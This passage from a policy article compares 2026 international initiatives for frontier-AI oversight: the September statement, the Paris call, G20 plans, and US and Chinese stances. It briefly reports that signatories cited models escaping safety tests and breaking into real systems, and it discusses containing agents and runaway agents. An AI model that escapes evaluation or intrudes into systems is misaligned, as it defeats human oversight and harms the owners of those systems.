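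The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified outsiders enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make trusted evaluation available in every region. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that could set standards, verify compliance and call governments together when AI passed agreed thresholds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and does not define the thresholds.

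The wording allows any of the three designs, although "verify compliance" suggests audits more than a shared laboratory. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not sign. Nor did France, Japan, India or Britain, which has the best-funded testing institute.

France organised its own meeting on 9 November. Leaders from eight other countries took part, as did the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. Six governments and ten companies signed the resulting Paris call. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended but did not sign. Google and Meta did not sign either, according to BetaKit. No official EU representative attended, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, although the European Commission has stronger legal powers over frontier models than any of the six governments that signed.

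The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating hacking, weapons risks and loss of control, building on the international network of institutes. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists further promises. Non-sensitive results will go into a public collection in a standard format. Governments plan to set up secure channels for whistleblowers and will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Developers will let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and keep a way to interrupt those models.

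Of the promised measures, the public collection could be the most useful for detecting political pressure. If several institutes published comparable results, outsiders could see when one was unusually lenient toward a particular company. A government could still hide an embarrassing result by calling it sensitive. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

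Governments were asking for different things in the year's initiatives, though many headlines treated the initiatives as similar. In the table, "not reported" means the available accounts do not mention the item.

| Initiative | Testing | Incidents | Means of stopping a model | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21-country statement, September | Mandatory before release, with outside experts | Governments share reports | Not reported | Consider a new international body |
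| US–China dialogue, September | Not reported | A channel between the two governments | Not reported | Regular talks |
| Paris call, November | Companies allow independent evaluation; timing not reported | Early warnings and reports | Developers keep a way to interrupt models | Use the existing network; study a new mechanism |

Only the September statement clearly asks for compulsory testing before release. Its signatories cited as a reason that models had recently escaped from safety tests and broken into real systems, but requiring tests by law would mean more tests of dangerous models. Any shared body would therefore need rules for containing models during testing. The Paris call, which includes a means of interrupting a model, comes closer to meeting that need.

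President Emmanuel Macron did get companies to accept the word "certification" that week, but in a separate, narrower charter on children. They would accept the principle of an audit and certification before putting models in children's hands, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were among the expected signatories. Macron described his efforts as the beginning of regulation for frontier AI and said he would press the Americans and Canadians to follow Europe.

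### Britain's G20 plans

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement when his country chairs the G20 in 2027. He has offered the expertise of UK AISI, and Libnanews reports that he wants to advance both international standards and the use of AI in medicine. The G20 is a reasonable place to try because the United States, China and the European Union all belong to it. However, it works by consensus, so either the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, could weaken or block an agreement.

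Japan's position may suggest what a G20 agreement could contain. At the Paris meeting its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer cooperation on evaluation but stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways. A common test for hacking, with each country setting its own pass mark, would fit that position. It would be much less than certification but would make national results comparable.

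### Washington's and Beijing's positions

The Trump administration has objected to global AI governance since its first weeks. In February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration at a Paris summit that China and India signed. Katz (2025) reports in *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'* that Vice President JD Vance had complained there of foreign governments "considering tightening the screws" on American technology companies. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China both backed a statement calling for safe and trustworthy AI. The statement contained no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*.

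The US government has good reasons for caution besides the risk of leaks and the loss of accountability to American voters. Many of the body's verdicts would apply to American companies, while countries with no frontier developers would help write the rules and lose little if those rules were too strict.

The administration is willing to work with other governments on its own terms. On 15 November the United States signed a declaration on AI supply chains with nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and South Korea. They agreed to protect chips, software, ports and data networks from "hostile actors", and proposed five working groups, one of them on AI security. Tseng (2026) adds in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* that the Commerce Department issued a rule the same day to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in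 other countries.

This group includes several of the countries Belfield's chips agreement would need. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both its declaration and the September statement. In principle, the members could make safety testing a condition of buying chips. But they formed the group to secure supplies and keep technology from rivals, and its declaration lets the United States lead without submitting its own models to anyone for testing.

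China's foreign ministry answered that AI was "a shared asset of humanity" and that countries should not form exclusive groups. The complaint is fair, since China would be asked to trust standards written by governments that are trying to deny it chips. China has also shown more interest than the United States in global institutions, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. But it did not sign the September statement or the Paris call, and it has not offered foreign testers access to its developers' unreleased models.

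Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for discussing incidents, with another exchange due by November. The Americans call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese call it "AI". Such a channel could prevent either government from mistaking a runaway agent for a state attack. It would also give both some practice in sharing bad news before anyone asks them to share test results.

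### A body with no models to test

The strongest objection to all three designs is that a body without the United States or China would have hardly any frontier models to examine. Clingendael's *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026) observes that the two countries dominate advanced models, computing power and applications. A certifier that examines only the second-best models might even do harm, if its existence led people to think somebody was checking the best ones.

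Developers could consent to outside testing, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in principle in Paris. Such consent is useful and needs no treaty, but it is fragile. In September the White House asked both companies to withhold models from British testers. A promise to a dozen foreign governments would be more embarrassing to break than a promise to one, but it would not give a company a legal defence against its own government.

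Market access is a better answer if the members include large markets. If twenty countries gave themselves powers like the European Commission's and sent their requests through one body, Washington would find it harder to pressure them one at a time. A developer could still sell them an older model and keep its most capable one for American customers, as Anthropic did for a time with Mythos 5.1.

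The remaining reply is to start with the countries that are willing. Trager and colleagues think that a club of aligned countries could begin sooner and share secrets more easily than a global body, though it would have less standing with countries outside it. France and Canada have their own developers, Mistral and Cohere, which both signed the Paris call. The club could also test any model with published weights without permission, including Chinese models that are only a few months behind the leading closed models at hacking.

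Those tests would come after release, too late to keep a model off the market. But they would show whether twenty countries could agree on a method, contain an agent and publish a result that one of their members disliked. Hospitals and banks would also learn what attackers could now download. If the club did this well for a few years, American developers might want its certificate, and an American president might find it harder to dismiss.

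European leaders are trying to reduce their dependence on foreign models. At a summit in Paris on 2 December, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, complained that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. Mistral and ASML plan to build European computing capacity for advanced models, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). If they succeed, a European-led evaluation body would have a European frontier model to test, but its members would also have an interest in protecting the company that developed it.
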